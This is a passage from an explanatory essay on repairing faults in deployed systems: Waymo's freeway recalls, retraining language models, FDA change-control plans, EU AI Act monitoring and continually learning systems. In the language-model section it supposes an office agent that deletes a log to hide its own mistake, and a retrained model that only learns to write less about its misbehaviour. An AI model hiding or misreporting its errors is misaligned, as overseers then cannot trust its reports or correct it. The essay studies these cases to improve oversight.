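The freeway failures went through the repair cycle several times within eight months. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring events, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the autumn ones.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them |
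| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software from June 16 and began to resume freeway service on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered a construction zone | Left all US freeways after a California ban, and filed another recall on November 19 |

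Waymo said that in the May events its cars had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June software addressed both problems by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them a higher priority and making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a construction zone.

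Slowing down is a sensible addition because it reduces the danger even when a car has not determined exactly where it is. But the car will only slow down if it detects that something may be wrong.

The autumn failures seem to share part of their cause with the earlier ones. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the official description of the problem, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins credits the quote to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but links to the federal recall filing. Poor recognition was also the problem in April, when cars missed the ramp signs, and at least a possible cause in May. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the other May problem, giving too much weight to avoiding hazards, came back.

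In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 fifth-generation systems. In November, it recalled 4,488 systems from the fifth and sixth generations, and the autumn incidents involved both. The June repair therefore did not prevent closed-lane incidents in the fifth generation, and the sixth had them too. This suggests a shared cause, but Waymo had not finished its remedy by late November, so its engineers may not yet have had a full explanation.

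A clean record may have misled Waymo in the summer. Before the June repair, cars entered closed lanes on three different days in a little over five weeks. If they entered none between June 25 and October 1, Waymo had 14 clean weeks after the repair. At the old rate, cars would have entered closed lanes on about eight days in that period. By the rule for clean records, that would be ample evidence of improvement, but eight incidents then followed in 37 days.

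The calculation fails if the summer was not comparable to the spring. Waymo brought freeway service back gradually, so its cars drove fewer freeway miles at first. The kinds of roadworks and the share of sixth-generation cars may also have changed. A company that wants to use the rule should count the closures its cars encountered, rather than weeks, and record how crews marked each one. Handling fifty closures marked with a barrier and a flashing arrow is little evidence that a car can handle one marked with a few widely spaced cones.

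The number of cars that entered closures may also overstate the number of separate failures. Five cars drove into closures on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Cars running the same software can misread the same cones in the same way, so seven entries at one site would be only one piece of evidence about recognition. They would also suggest a weakness in how the cars share information, which better recognition would not fix. If the first car to enter a closed lane had warned the others, as Waymo's fleet can now be told of a power cut, the rest might have stayed out.

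At a rate of eight incidents in 37 days, it would have taken about two weeks without an incident to show any improvement from the November 6 update. But the cars entered the construction zone on the third day. The next day, Rivers reports, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on the shoulder.

### Waymo's defence and the regulator's case

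The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered zones where people and machines were working. It said the cars' operation on freeways poses "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

Waymo replies that the incidents that led to the November recall involved no collisions or injuries. It calls the recalls "standard steps" as it moves into more complex driving environments, and argues that its cars make roads safer overall.

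None of the eleven incidents caused an injury, which is encouraging but proves little, because that record is compatible with an injury rate of up to 24% in such incidents. Waymo's low crash rate is much stronger evidence of safety in general, but the company calculates it for surface streets, so it is not evidence against a complaint about freeways.

The argument that recalls are a normal part of improvement is better. A company that reports its failures, takes its cars off the freeway and repairs them is doing what improvement requires, and Waymo restricted freeway driving in both April and May before anyone was hurt. The weak step was the return to service, because both times Waymo judged its changes good enough and cars then drove into closed lanes again. After the second return, the DMV had good reason to want evidence that didn't depend on Waymo's own judgement.

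Such evidence could come from a test that Waymo's engineers had not seen. On a private road, crews could lay out closures that are legal but unusual, with missing cones, signs facing the wrong way or a worker standing where an arrow board should be. If the cars handled 60 such layouts without an error, the upper bound on their failure rate in layouts of that kind would be 5%. The test could expose a repair that works only for the closure layouts that prompted it, though passing would not prove the cars safe on a freeway.

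### Repairing a language model by training

Waymo could correct the school-bus fault by changing which of two rules takes priority. Anyone who can read the software can check that the change is there. When a language model misbehaves, its developers usually can't find a rule to change. They train it on examples of better behaviour, and then have to work out what it has learned.

Suppose an office agent lost a file and deleted the log to hide the mistake. Its developers could write a thousand versions of that story, with different files and logs, and train the agent to own up in each. It might learn to be open about its mistakes, or it might learn only to leave logs alone after losing a file, and still hide a payment sent to the wrong supplier. Testing it on a new version of the story wouldn't show which it had learned, because it would do well either way.

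*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compared narrow and broad training of this kind on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

Broader training carried over better. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

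One explanation is that reasons apply to more situations than examples do. An agent that has learned why hiding a mistake harms the people who rely on it can apply that reason to payments as well as logs. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a model might also learn a general tone of good conduct without understanding the reasons.

The low score after broad training is also better evidence than the same score after narrow training would be. The developers had not adjusted the model on cases like those in the test, so the test was still close to independent. If they now trained the model on the test's dilemmas, it would lose that independence as a test. The robot's engineers would have the same problem if they designed their repair around all 20 recorded failures.

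Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was more cautious half a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over in specific experiments on older models, while Lindsey's comment concerns what tends to happen. Developers should therefore expect a training repair to be narrower than it appears, and should look for failures in situations that share the original failure's underlying fault but none of its surface details.

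Replaying real conversations with the old and new models helps test whether a repair holds, because users supply situations that no trainer wrote. Developers still have to allow for the possibility that the new model has only learned to write less about its misbehaviour, which may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over Sol.

Retraining a model to repair a failure may also change unrelated behavior, and a later training run may undo the repair. Where the harm is specific enough, putting the repair outside the model is safer. For example, the office agent's developers can add "delete a log" to the list of actions that need approval. The approval requirement still applies if the model changes, but it covers only the actions on the list.

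### Approving changes before anyone needs them

US federal regulators do not approve a car's software before release, so Waymo can install a repair first and file the recall afterwards. A medical device manufacturer, by contrast, generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If a model would benefit from retraining every few months, waiting for that review can leave patients with an outdated version.

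In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a plan for future changes to a device together with the device itself. In December 2024, the FDA published its final guidance on what such a "predetermined change control plan" should contain for AI-enabled device software. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If a later change stays within the plan and passes the plan's tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

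A plan for a sepsis alarm might allow retraining on each hospital's own records. The manufacturer could commit to testing every new version on patients whose records were not used in training, and to releasing it only if it catches at least 80% of cases with no more false alarms than the old version. A hospital like Michigan could then get a suitable threshold without waiting for the FDA.

This works well for expected problems, such as a change in the mix of patients, but is less useful after a real surprise. Retraining would not have corrected the first Epic model's reliance on antibiotic orders if the developers had kept those orders as inputs, and a retraining plan would not normally cover a change of inputs. The manufacturer would have to return to the FDA when a quick repair mattered most. That delay is defensible, because engineers who have just discovered they misunderstood their system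 are not in the best position to approve its repair alone.

The plan also sets the tests before anyone knows how the new version will perform, so developers can't lower the standard when an update narrowly misses it or choose a group of patients that makes the update look better.

### Monitoring after sale in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for monitoring them after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner if someone has died.

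Most of this has not taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later one applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Some of those laws have their own monitoring duties, so some of these products must still be monitored during the delay.

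Requiring providers to monitor their systems helps only if they record the right information. A provider that counts complaints could miss failures nobody complained about, just as citations may miss school-bus violations nobody filmed. It could also report each incident separately without noticing that 12 of them had the same cause. To judge a repair, a regulator needs the number of failures before and after it, the amount of use in each period and the cause of each failure. NHTSA asks about all three in its school-bus inquiry, a year after the repair.

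### Systems that keep learning

Learning during use makes each step of the repair cycle harder, even though it could let a system repair itself after every failure.

Every change starts a new track record, so if a robot adjusts its planner every night, its month without failures on the ground floor is spread over about 30 slightly different versions. The version that caused a failure may no longer exist when an engineer investigates, unless someone saved a copy each night. Twenty robots that learn on different wards will also end up with different planners, so a repair that works on one may fail on another.

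The system can also become less accurate when it learns from outcomes that its own warnings changed. Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat them early and prevent 40 of those cases, so the records show only 20 cases among the 100 flagged patients. An alarm that learns from these records will rate similar patients as low-risk and may stop flagging them, so more of them will fall ill. Recording which patients the doctors treated helps, but it does not show who would have fallen ill without treatment. Withholding the alarm from a random group would show this, but it would leave some of those patients without a warning.

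Users can also influence what an agent learns. If an office agent learns from which requests staff approve, and hurried staff approve everything on Friday afternoons, it may learn that it can delete old folders without explanation. This change in behaviour would go untested because nobody decided to make it.

If a system keeps learning, the AI Act requires its developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act also exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA's plans can likewise cover updates that a device makes automatically. Both arrangements need someone to set limits on how the system may change, which is hard for a system meant to adapt to things its designers did not expect.

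A practical compromise is to train a copy of the system that controls nothing, and to release the result in steps. The hospital could retrain its alarm every night but start using a new version only once a month, after testing it on patients it had not learned from. It would keep the previous version ready in case the new one did worse. It would also need different test patients each month, because if it kept adjusting the alarm until it passed on the same 300, those patients would gradually become part of its training.
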